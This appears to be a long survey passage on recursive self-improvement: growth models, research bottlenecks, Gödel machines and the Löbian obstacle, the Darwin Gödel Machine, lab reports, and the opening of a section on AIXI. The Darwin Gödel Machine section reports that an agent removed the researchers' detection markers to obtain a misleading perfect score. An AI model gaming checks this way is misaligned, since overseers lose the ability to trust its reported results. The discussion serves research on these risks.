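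Even in continuous models, growth can be faster than exponential without diverging. If A increases at a rate proportional to A × log A, capability grows doubly exponentially, meaning its logarithm grows exponentially. Kurzweil preferred this form because he found it hard to see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. Only a narrow range of continuous equations produces such growth, but Ord argues that we should expect it by default once rounds of self-improvement take time.

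Rising growth rates are therefore not a sign of an approaching singularity. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, the curve would keep getting steeper but never reach infinity in finite time, although the earlier economic models would suggest that it would. Ord concludes more broadly that measurements over a limited period cannot confirm or exclude a singularity without strong assumptions about the growth equation, because whether one occurs depends on the whole future course of growth.

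Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to the current method of printing chips may take decades, improving a model's initial training takes months, and changing the software that surrounds a model may take seconds. The fastest loops touch only a small part of what makes a system good at AI research, so they would probably run out of improvements unless the slower ones also advanced. Ord therefore finds it plausible that human research will first produce steady exponential growth, which will become faster than exponential as AI takes over and the generation time falls. When the generation time reaches its minimum, growth would settle into a new, much faster exponential, and it would finally flatten out near some ceiling.

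The process could still be fast and dangerous. Even if AI only made research ten times as fast, with no further feedback, each year would bring as much progress as a decade would have without it.

### Falling research productivity

Thorstad expects a slowdown mainly because good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easily fooled fish bite first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty drugs approved in the United States, but by the 2000s it yielded less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad adds that artificial researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems rather than the researchers.

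He is probably right about that, but the economic models already include the effect as β, and they still produce acceleration if each discovery adds enough labour to outweigh it. Thorstad's historical cases mostly lack this feedback, since a better variety of wheat does not create more plant breeders. So they show that β is above zero, which nobody disputes, but not whether it is larger than λ.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that when progress is steady, the return to research equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. Computer chips are the best-known example of ideas getting harder to find, and are where the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found the eighteenfold fall in research productivity that Thorstad cites. Even so, the number of transistors doubled about every two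 years while research effort doubled about every ten, so the return was about 5, which easily passes the test for acceleration. The result doesn't carry over directly to AI software, partly because Bloom and colleagues' measure of effort includes spending on equipment, whereas in a pure software loop only labour grows.

The strongest recent case for acceleration is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI policy institute GovAI. Its authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper takes its estimates of the return to AI research from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields. The 90% intervals are wide, at roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last excludes values below 1, at which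 progress would fade.

Chan and colleagues use the averages of the central estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, to calculate what would happen after full automation if nothing else held research back. Software efficiency now doubles about every 4.5 months. Each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before, so after nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today. The calculation reaches infinity at around month 19, which they accept is impossible. Economists have tested equations of this kind on technologies that improve by a few percent a year, and nobody knows whether the equations hold at such speeds.

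The estimate of 1.40 for λ is odd, because λ is supposed to represent duplicated effort, which should keep it at or below 1. A value of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers would more than double progress. The most likely explanation is that the researchers in the data also had rapidly growing compute, and some of the progress due to compute is counted as theirs. Chan and colleagues warn that this could make the return to research look too high. Setting λ to 1 while keeping the same ratio, which the data constrain better than either parameter alone, would lengthen their 17 months to about 23. If the ratio itself is too high, the acceleration might disappear.

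Other errors could bias the estimates in the opposite direction. Most estimates leave out improvements after a model's initial training, and they treat researchers as interchangeable, although even very many mediocre ones may not replace a genius. Ho and Whitfill also measure research effort by the number of authors who publish in a field, which could bias the result either way. On this evidence, a return above 1 is somewhat more likely than not, but far from established.

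Automation could also speed up research greatly before any feedback starts. OpenAI can generate around ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and in one set of AI research tasks, models used about half a million tokens on runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second, Chan and colleagues estimate that this capacity is equivalent to 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Their estimate assumes that AI systems as good as human experts would cost no more to run than today's. Frontier companies now employ only thousands of researchers. With λ = 0.5, a thousandfold increase in labour would make research about 32 times as fast, even if diminishing returns then slowed it down.

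### Bottlenecks

The parts of research that AI can't speed up limit the total gain. Thorstad, following the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, points out that speeding up nine-tenths of a process makes it at most ten times as fast. In hardware, the slow parts are likely to include mining materials, building factories and generating electricity. Thorstad concludes that fast, sustained self-improvement requires overcoming every major bottleneck.

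Cunningham and colleagues show how this could produce a growth spurt that soon ends. If training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them, then even reducing that process's compute to zero would only halve the total. Some processes also have little room for improvement. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Progress would look explosive while AI made the easy improvements, then stall.

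This argument weakens if the slow part shrinks. If AI can handle 99% of the work instead of 90%, the maximum speed-up rises from tenfold to a hundredfold. In a 2026 working paper, Davidson, the economist Basil Halperin and colleagues model research fields that feed into one another, such as software and hardware. Chan and colleagues report that growth in this model can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation spreads through both fields fast enough. This shows only that explosive growth is possible, because nobody has good data on which research tasks will resist automation or for how long.

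Some tasks take a long time however much labour is available. Training a frontier model, for example, can take three months or more. Laboratories can partly avoid this delay by repeatedly improving the same model after its initial training, or by finding ways to train a new one with less computation, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much either method can help. In Ord's terms, training time may set the minimum length of a generation.

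Data could be a bottleneck too. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can generate attempts and learn from automatic checks of the results, and much of AI research has the same advantage. Biology relies more on slow, costly experiments in the real world. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that rapid acceleration is more likely at first in the narrow capabilities useful for improving algorithms, which are all the software loop needs, than in the broad capabilities on which the economy depends.

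### Physical limits and weak outputs

Thorstad also expects physical limits to constrain self-improvement. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if engineers push too much energy through them, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. These limits apply most directly to hardware, so a loop that runs through software could continue on existing chips, though not indefinitely. Chan and colleagues agree that the return to research must eventually fall below 1, and say that nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

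Ord lists several ceilings that an intelligence explosion could reach long before the limits of intelligence itself. The best possible neural network might be much worse than some other kind of program, the available training data might lack information that the system needs, or the first system might have flaws that it can't overcome. An explosion could therefore end well short of the near-perfect reasoner people often imagine, and different starting points could lead to different end points.

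Thorstad's remaining objection is that outputs grow more slowly than inputs. He cites research by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each, computing power rose exponentially but performance improved at best linearly. If intelligence behaves the same way, computing power would have to grow faster than exponentially for intelligence to grow exponentially, and faster still for intelligence to grow hyperbolically.

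This objection depends on how one measures performance. Chess ratings are logarithmic, as Ord notes, so a steady rise in rating means an exponential rise in a program's odds against a fixed opponent. Cunningham and colleagues avoid much of the problem by asking how a gain in capability affects research. They multiply the effect of a higher score on research by the effect of more research on the score, so the choice of scale cancels out. The loop then depends on whether better algorithms lead to enough additional research, which a straight line on a chart of chess ratings does little to show.

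### Whether compute limits the loop

AI researchers need compute to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments. If the number of artificial researchers rises a thousandfold while the supply of chips stays fixed, each researcher has a thousandth as much compute for experiments. Whether this stops progress depends on how easily more thinking can replace experiments.

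Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in 2025 by comparing how AI companies divided their resources between researchers and experiments as the relative prices changed. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Chan and colleagues explain that the answer depends on whether useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they do, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion. Better algorithms wouldn't remove the obstacle, because they would reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs by the same factor. If researchers can learn enough from small experiments, the obstacle may be much weaker. Researchers already extrapolate from very small models to large ones, though small tests may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales.

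Later evidence makes the obstacle look more serious. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress has depended on scale. By their estimate, better algorithms for initial training have cut the compute needed by a factor of about 2.5 a year for frontier models, but only about 1.5 for small ones. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger benefits with a lot of compute than with little. So some apparent progress in software may have needed growing compute to have any effect.

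Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version with a formula in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic quality and training compute. With training compute fixed at 10, raising algorithmic quality from 5 to 10 raises capability from 50 to 100, but further improvements to the algorithms add nothing. The real limit is probably less strict, but if it is anything like this, automated researchers could discover much better algorithms and gain little capability from them until someone builds more data centres.

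AI could help to pay for those data centres. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* separates the software loop from loops in which AI designs better chips or helps to produce more of them. Cunningham and colleagues add a financial loop, in which better AI earns more revenue, which buys more compute and data to improve AI further. Several loops together can produce acceleration even when none could alone. If the software loop has a strength of 0.7, where 1 is the threshold for acceleration, and the financial loops add 0.4, the total is 1.1. The financial loops are slower than the software loop because they depend on factories, power stations and permits. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led companies to cancel at least twenty American data-centre projects.

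### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues also try to measure the current software loop, in which people and AI do research together. They multiply three quantities. If the product is greater than 1, growth accelerates without any increase in outside inputs. They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling every year. They measure the effect of efficiency on capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score calculated from many benchmarks. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to this score. The third quantity is how much each additional point increases research effort.

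Based on these figures, the threshold is about 15% more research effort per point. At that rate, the 4.5 points gained from doubling efficiency would double research effort, which is just enough to keep efficiency growing at a steady pace. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

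The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, engineers at Anthropic reported that a newer model made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, this is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required about a tenfold rise. Cunningham and colleagues think that even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A separate survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or about 2% to 4% per point.

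This comparison is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, but they also cite a 2026 estimate that it rises tenfold when the whole process of building a model is counted. With that figure and the same growth in research inputs, the return to research would be about 2 and the threshold would fall to roughly 7% per point. A fourfold gain in productivity would then be enough for acceleration, but a twofold gain would not. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

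Averages over 16 points also hide any recent change. The benefit per point has probably risen, since the latest models do far more of the research work than those of early 2025. Chan and colleagues accept that the loop was still below the threshold but think newer systems are probably approaching it.

Evidence from one task is less favourable to a rapid acceleration. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, participants made 82 improvements that together made training 33 times as fast. METR estimated that each further 1% took a person about 16 hours, most of it spent on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record, and The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that AI agents have so far made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty,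 2026) compares such agents to robots picking apples, drawing on observers who say that AI collects only the low-hanging fruit. If that is right, the first months of automation could bring a burst of easy improvements that would be a poor guide to the pace afterwards.

The speed of progress is a poor guide to the strength of the self-improvement loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a number like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. Above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later rounds of development, and below 1, its effects die out. AI research could cross this threshold before anyone noticed an acceleration, just as an epidemic can start to grow while there are still few cases. A company could also make rapid progress below the threshold because its research was very productive to begin with.

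To calculate the return to research, economists have to know how a laboratory divides its spending between people, experiments and running AI systems as researchers. Companies keep most of these figures private, which limits how good the estimates can be. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on spending to run AI systems as researchers, although OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

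## Self-improving programs in theory and in practice

The growth models assume that each round of self-improvement produces a better system. But a program that changes its own code needs a way to tell an improvement from a mistake. It could prove in advance that a change will help, or make the change and test the result.

### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will be beneficial. The program is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a formal statement can refer to itself.

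The machine begins with two programs. The solver acts in the world, and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The proof searcher looks for improvements. It works from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own starting code, whatever the designers know about the environment, and a utility function, which is typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The process then runs as follows:

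1. The proof searcher writes a candidate program that would change some or all of the machine's code.
2. It tries to prove from the axioms that running the candidate now would give higher expected utility than leaving the code alone and searching further.
3. If it finds a proof, the machine runs the candidate immediately. Otherwise it moves on to other candidates and other proofs.
4. After a rewrite, the new code takes over. It may include a new proof searcher.

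Step 2 compares the rewrite with continuing to search, not just with the present code's performance. Suppose a rewrite would make the solver 5% better but delete the proof searcher, which would otherwise find a 50% improvement next week. Switching now would be worse than waiting, so if the axioms are true, the machine can't prove that it should switch. Schmidhuber therefore calls every rewrite that passes the test "globally optimal", but this means only that the rewrite beats waiting for anything this proof searcher would have found. A far better program may exist that the searcher would never have reached.

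The same test protects the machine's goals, since the machine can replace its utility function only if the replacement is better according to the old one.

### Why the proofs are hard to find

Some proofs should be easy. If the machine spends much of its time in one subroutine and a small change would make that subroutine twice as fast, it only has to show whether making the change has higher utility than not making it, without calculating either utility exactly.

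Other improvements are impossible in principle. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system of this kind that includes arithmetic cannot prove some true statements, and "this rewrite is useful" may be one of them. Rice's theorem shows that no general procedure can answer any nontrivial question about what programs compute. Schmidhuber replies that Rice's theorem concerns infinite domains, whereas a real machine encounters a limited number of events in a limited lifetime.

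Time is a more practical problem. The proof searcher runs short programs that write proofs, and gives each a share of its time that shrinks rapidly with the program's length. Suppose the programming language has ten instructions and the program needed to write a certain proof is 20 instructions long. That program gets one part in 10²⁰ of the time, so if it would take a microsecond by itself, the search could take about three million years. Schmidhuber proves that his method is as fast as possible apart from a constant factor of this kind, which doesn't grow with the difficulty of the proof. The machine might discover how to speed up its proof searcher, but it would have to use the original, slow searcher to do so.

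The axioms are probably the biggest problem. A programmer can sometimes prove that a faster routine gives the same answers as a slower one, but nobody knows how to write axioms that would let a program prove that a new training method will make a neural network better at biology. Schmidhuber says such limits need not worry us, because humans can't do much either if no proof exists that a rewrite is useful. That seems wrong, since people constantly adopt improvements they have tried out but can't prove are useful.

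### The Löbian obstacle

A program that relies on proof also has trouble trusting its successors. If it could predict in detail what a more intelligent successor would do, it would already be as intelligent as the successor. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) calls this the Vingean principle, after Vernor Vinge. The program therefore has to judge its successor by general facts about how the successor makes decisions.

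In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that act only after proving that an action serves their goal. Suppose that agent A, which proves things in a theory T, is deciding whether to build a faster agent B that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. A needs an argument like this:

1. B will take an action only if T proves that the action serves the goal.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
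3. Therefore every action B takes will serve the goal.

A has to prove line 2 within T, but Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, shows that it can't. The theorem says that if a theory containing arithmetic can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S. If T could prove that everything it proves is true, it could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1 is true". By Löb's theorem, T could then prove that 0 = 1. So T can prove that everything it proves is true only if it is inconsistent, which would make its proofs worthless.

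A can approve B if B uses a weaker theory, as Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ add the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can trust a successor that uses T₉₉. Each successor can prove less than its predecessor, though it may be faster. After a hundred generations, the latest agent uses T₀ and can't approve another successor in this way.

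A program that rewrites itself has the same problem. Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that such a program can't even confirm that its reasoning before the change was sound. The Gödel machine seems to face this obstacle too, because the value of searching further depends on rewrites it would later make because of its own proofs.

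### Ways round it

Weaver suggests letting the new agent think but not act, so that it serves as an assistant to the old one. For a program that modifies itself, this could mean protecting some of its code from being rewritten. The protected code would then never improve, and it could limit how much the rest improves.

Another way is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces Löb's theorem to sentences that refer to themselves, combined with three common assumptions about belief: an agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs, believes that it has those beliefs, and believes everything its logic can prove. Many models of rational agents in game theory and computer science use such logics, which become inconsistent when the agents reason about themselves. The paper offers two logics that avoid the problem, but any such logic must weaken an assumption that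 looks reasonable on its own.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, give up certainty instead. They build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for agents that reason with probabilities, and ask when an agent that maximises expected utility would have no reason to modify itself. An agent that chooses its entire plan of action at once has no reason to, provided rewards depend only on behaviour, because a plan that includes self-modification is then worth exactly as much as one that leads to the same behaviour without it. But no realistic agent can make all its future decisions in one calculation. An agent that did so would also have no need to trust its later self, which would have nothing left to decide.

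Demski and colleagues have to assume that an agent that makes decisions one at a time never works against itself. Suppose an agent must press a button twice and can't remember the other press. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing for mixing them. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that it presses red the other time, red is worth $4 on average and green only $2. It therefore presses red twice and gets half of what it could have had, so it has a good reason to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues exclude cases like this with an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable". They also try narrower assumptions, but describe all their results as sketches. Even a complete proof would show only that an agent had no reason to change, which would help keep a safe agent safe but wouldn't show that the agent could make itself more capable.

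MIRI concedes that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. Today's AI systems learn from data and don't prove anything before they act, so the Löbian obstacle does not stop them from improving. But because of the obstacle, nobody can use formal proof to give a general guarantee that an improved system will keep the goals of the old one.

Proof may still be useful for narrower purposes. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that each self-modification should come with a proof, which language models could help write. For example, a program might have to prove that its new version will never delete a user's files. This is much easier than proving that the new version is better, and a fixed checker outside the program could verify the proof.

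### What testing can guarantee

A program that tests its changes can accept an improvement even when nobody knows how to prove that it is one. But testing has limits too. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) defines a gate as an automatic procedure that examines a proposed update and always reaches a decision to accept or reject it. The paper proves that no gate can accept every real improvement and nothing else.

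Suppose the present program outputs 0, and a program counts as better if it outputs 1. Someone proposes an update that contains a copy of the gate and uses it to test the update itself. The update then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate therefore either accepts a program that is no better than the old one or rejects a real improvement. Moser and colleagues extend the result to gates that use randomness and may be wrong up to a third of the time, and to programs that need to find only one improvement in a list of proposals.

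Moser and colleagues acknowledge that, for a single update, the result is close to Rice's theorem. Every gate must fail on some possible update, but a gate could still correctly judge nearly all the updates that anyone proposes. A gate that rejected every update it couldn't verify would miss some improvements but never accept a bad update.

Moser and colleagues' result about repeated testing is more worrying in practice. If each test has a time limit and the list of proposals is finite, a program can find a higher test score, if there is one, by trying every proposal. But Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which the test score rises every time while true performance falls. If each test lasts an hour, for example, every new version might do slightly better in the first hour and slightly worse on jobs that take a week.

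### The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at the University of British Columbia and Sakana AI presented in 2025, replaces the proofs with tests. It starts with one coding agent, a language model with simple tools for running commands and editing files. The system keeps an archive of agents and selects one in each round, favouring those that score well or have few descendants. A language model analyses a record of the agent's failures and suggests a change, which the agent then makes to its own code. The system tests the new agent on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

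The archive of earlier agents matters because a mediocre agent may have excellent descendants. When the researchers made the system always build on its latest version, it made little progress.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in public software projects, had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of problems in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents had given themselves better editing tools and begun to generate several solutions and choose among them. The system improved only the software around the language model. The model itself stayed fixed, as did the benchmarks and the rules for managing the archive.

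The agent's ability to improve itself probably rose somewhat. Modifying an agent is a programming task, so a better programmer should be better at modifying itself. When the researchers tested this by having the original agent make all the changes, the gains tapered off quickly. But there is no evidence in the results that the gains would keep growing, and a fixed model presumably limits how far they can go.

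In the same experiment, the researchers asked the system to correct a fault in which the language model claimed to have used tools that it hadn't used. One agent got a misleading perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect the fault.

Later systems change how the program chooses or tests its agents. The Huxley Gödel Machine, which a group including Schmidhuber published later in 2025, rates an agent by how well its descendants perform, because an agent that programs well may still produce poor successors. It therefore selects more directly for the ability to self-improve, although it too uses a fixed language model and a fixed benchmark. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, from 2026, lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents. This improves part of the process that produces improvements, but it makes progress harder to measure, because a rising score could mean that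 the agents improved or that the test became easier.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, has affected the training of frontier models. Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic evaluators score the results, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve made an operation used in training Gemini 23% faster, which reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the operation took only about 5% of the training time, so even eliminating it would have saved no more than that.

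AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini and has made Gemini cheaper to train, so the two form a self-improving loop. The loop is weak, though. AlphaEvolve did not make Gemini more intelligent, and Google DeepMind described the gains as moderate and said that each turn of the loop takes months.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, adopt a distinction between weak and strong recursive self-improvement. In the weak kind, a system gets better at its tasks within a fixed method and soon meets diminishing returns. In the strong kind, it also gets better at improving itself. They conclude that no system in use has convincingly achieved the strong kind. This is fair if they mean sustained improvement, though the Darwin Gödel Machine seems to have achieved a little of the strong kind.

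### Whether self-improvement needs a model of the self

Many of these loops level off quickly. A language model that criticises and revises its own answers stops improving after a few rounds, and can make its reasoning worse without outside feedback. Models trained on the output of earlier models can lose variety with each generation, which researchers call model collapse.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that such systems are below a threshold. They take the idea from John von Neumann, who argued in the 1940s that machines below a certain complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves, while more complex ones can build their equals or betters. His self-reproducing machine contains a blueprint of itself. It follows the blueprint to build its offspring and also gives them a copy.

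Zhang and colleagues propose that the equivalent of the blueprint for self-improvement is introspection, the ability to simulate one's own operations. They describe a program that simulates itself for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and changes its code in response. A standard theorem in the theory of computation guarantees that such programs can exist. They conjecture that a system can sustain recursive self-improvement only if its first self-improving version has this structure. In their view, current language models have only part of it, since they can monitor themselves to some extent but have incomplete access to their own workings.

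Under the conjecture, introspection is necessary but not sufficient, and Zhang and colleagues have no way to measure how close a system is to the threshold. The loops may also level off for simpler reasons, such as a lack of outside feedback or a language model that never changes. An earlier experiment hints at some kind of threshold. In Eric Zelikman and colleagues' Self-Taught Optimizer, a program that improves other programs also worked on its own code. It got better with GPT-4 and worse with the weaker GPT-3.5. But GPT-4 was better at programming in general, so the result is only weak evidence about introspection in particular.

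The conjecture also depends on what counts as the system. A language model by itself can't read its own parameters, but an AI agent with access to the files that contain them could launch a copy of itself, observe how the copy performs, and train a modified version. The agent would not need to understand how it works, just as evolution improved organisms that did not understand how they worked. Engineers could cross the threshold by giving an agent the right permissions, if running a copy counts as self-simulation. Even if introspection requires real understanding, Zhang and colleagues have not shown that trial and error can't replace it.

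### What the laboratories report

A company that develops AI can change everything that the Darwin Gödel Machine kept fixed, including the language model. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic reported these figures itself and used its own models to produce the ratings, so the figures are not independent evidence.

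Anthropic has also reported finding no sustained twofold acceleration. The two findings are compatible, because even if Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because people have to check the work that Claude leads. The effect is also hard to isolate, since the company's staff, computing power and models all change at once.

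Outsiders have little direct evidence of their own. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Conitzer (2026) describes asking a publicly available AI system to train the largest language model it could. From one short prompt, the system trained a small model from scratch, and it made some improvements when he asked. The new model was far less capable than the system that built it, as one would expect with so little computing power. Conitzer concludes that AI can carry out many of the steps in making a new model, but he doesn't think this shows that AI can contribute radically new ideas.

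Conitzer also took part in a working group that had to list the conditions under which pursuing recursive self-improvement would make sense. The members soon found that they had to define the term. If it includes a process that AI greatly accelerates while people still do some steps, Conitzer thinks it already seems to be happening.

### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously done so, and nine were academics. The other five worked elsewhere in industry or for nonprofits.

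Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people, 20 of whom considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 of the interviews contained technical reasons for doubting that growth would be explosive. The most common reason was a shortage of computing power, which came up in 11 interviews. A shortage of data came up in five.

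The researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path from today's systems to automated AI research. Academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles that would require new ideas. People at the companies had watched models improve quickly and had seen earlier objections fail. Academics remembered decades of broken promises about AI, and some thought that talk of an intelligence explosion could damage their reputations. Some participants also pointed out that people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join the companies, which have a financial incentive to exaggerate it. So people inside the companies have better information but also stronger biases, and the interviews can't show which matters more.

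The interviews also cannot show how common these opinions are among AI researchers. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only about one in seven took part. They found seven participants through published work on subjects such as intelligence explosions, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. One person coded the answers by theme, and Claude sorted participants' positions into categories for some of the comparisons. The interviews took place before the increase that Anthropic reported in 2026.

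Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected AI to have more trouble with the ideas. One PhD student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical. Two others thought AI could easily produce plenty of ideas, and that the difficulty would be telling the good ones from the bad. The Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve avoid this difficulty by working on problems where a computer can score each attempt. The only reliable test of a new idea about how to build AI may be months of experiments.

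## The ideal universal reasoner: Solomonoff induction and AIXI

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined AIXI, an agent meant to choose the best possible actions in any world that a computer could simulate. He started by defining an ideal, whereas a self-improving program starts from what already exists and tries to improve it. AIXI is the most precise description so far of a universal reasoner, a system that can in principle learn or reason its way to competence in any domain of a very wide class. Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can carry out the calculation that defines it, but the definition lets researchers ask fairly exact questions about how far self-improvement could go.

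AIXI combines a prediction method Ray Solomonoff published in 1964 with the standard rule of decision theory, which is to choose the action with the highest expected value.

### Simplicity as the length of a program

Any method of prediction has to choose between explanations that fit the data equally well. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, give the example of an IQ question that asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The obvious answer is 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k runs from 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. People answer 10 because "add two" is the simpler rule. Preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data is known as Occam's razor.

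Kolmogorov complexity turns simplicity into a number. The complexity of a piece of data x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x:

K(x) = the smallest ℓ(p) for which U(p) = x

Here ℓ(p) is the length of program p, and U is the reference machine, the universal computer chosen to run the programs. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A trillion coin flips almost certainly have high complexity, because the program has to contain nearly the whole list. Most strings also have high complexity. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than 10 bits.

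No program can calculate K for every string. To be sure that a program is the shortest one for a string, one would have to know what all the shorter programs output. Some of those run for a very long time and others never stop, and there is no general method for telling which are which.

K also depends on the reference machine, but only to a limited extent. Any universal machine can run another machine's programs using a translator, so switching machines adds at most the translator's length to the complexity of any string. This is called the invariance theorem. If the translator is 500 bits long, the difference hardly matters for a file of a billion bits, but it matters a great deal for a rule that is only 10 bits long.

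### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff's method keeps every program that reproduces the data so far and gives each one a weight of 2^(−L), where L is the program's length in bits. Each additional bit halves the weight, since a bit has two possible values. The method then predicts the next observation by a weighted vote of these programs.

Suppose only two programs fit the data, one of 10 bits and one of 15. Their weights are 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻¹⁵, a ratio of 32 to 1, so the shorter program has 32/33 of the total weight. If the shorter program predicts a 0 and the longer one a 1, the method gives 0 a probability of about 97%. If a 1 appears, the shorter program is eliminated and the longer one has all the weight. In reality, infinitely many programs fit any finite data, but long ones have very little weight.

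This method learns fast. Suppose a 15-bit program generates a sequence of zeros and ones, and the predictor always goes with the majority of the weight. The programs' weights initially sum to at most 1, provided no program is the beginning of another. Whenever the majority is wrong, at least half of the remaining weight disappears. The true program always keeps its weight of 2⁻¹⁵, so the predictor can make at most 15 mistakes, however long the sequence. If the sequence involves chance and some program can compute the true probabilities, the method's probabilities rapidly approach them, as Hutter (2009) explains in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*.

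### The AIXI formula

Solomonoff's predictor only watches. AIXI also acts, and its actions affect what it sees next. In each turn it takes an action a and receives an observation o and a reward r, which might be 1 for winning a game of chess and 0 at all other times. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the rule for choosing the action in turn k of a life that lasts m turns:

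aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The brackets after each "max" and "Σ" show what it ranges over. The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- 2^(−ℓ(q)) is Solomonoff's weight for a program q, which here stands for a possible world.
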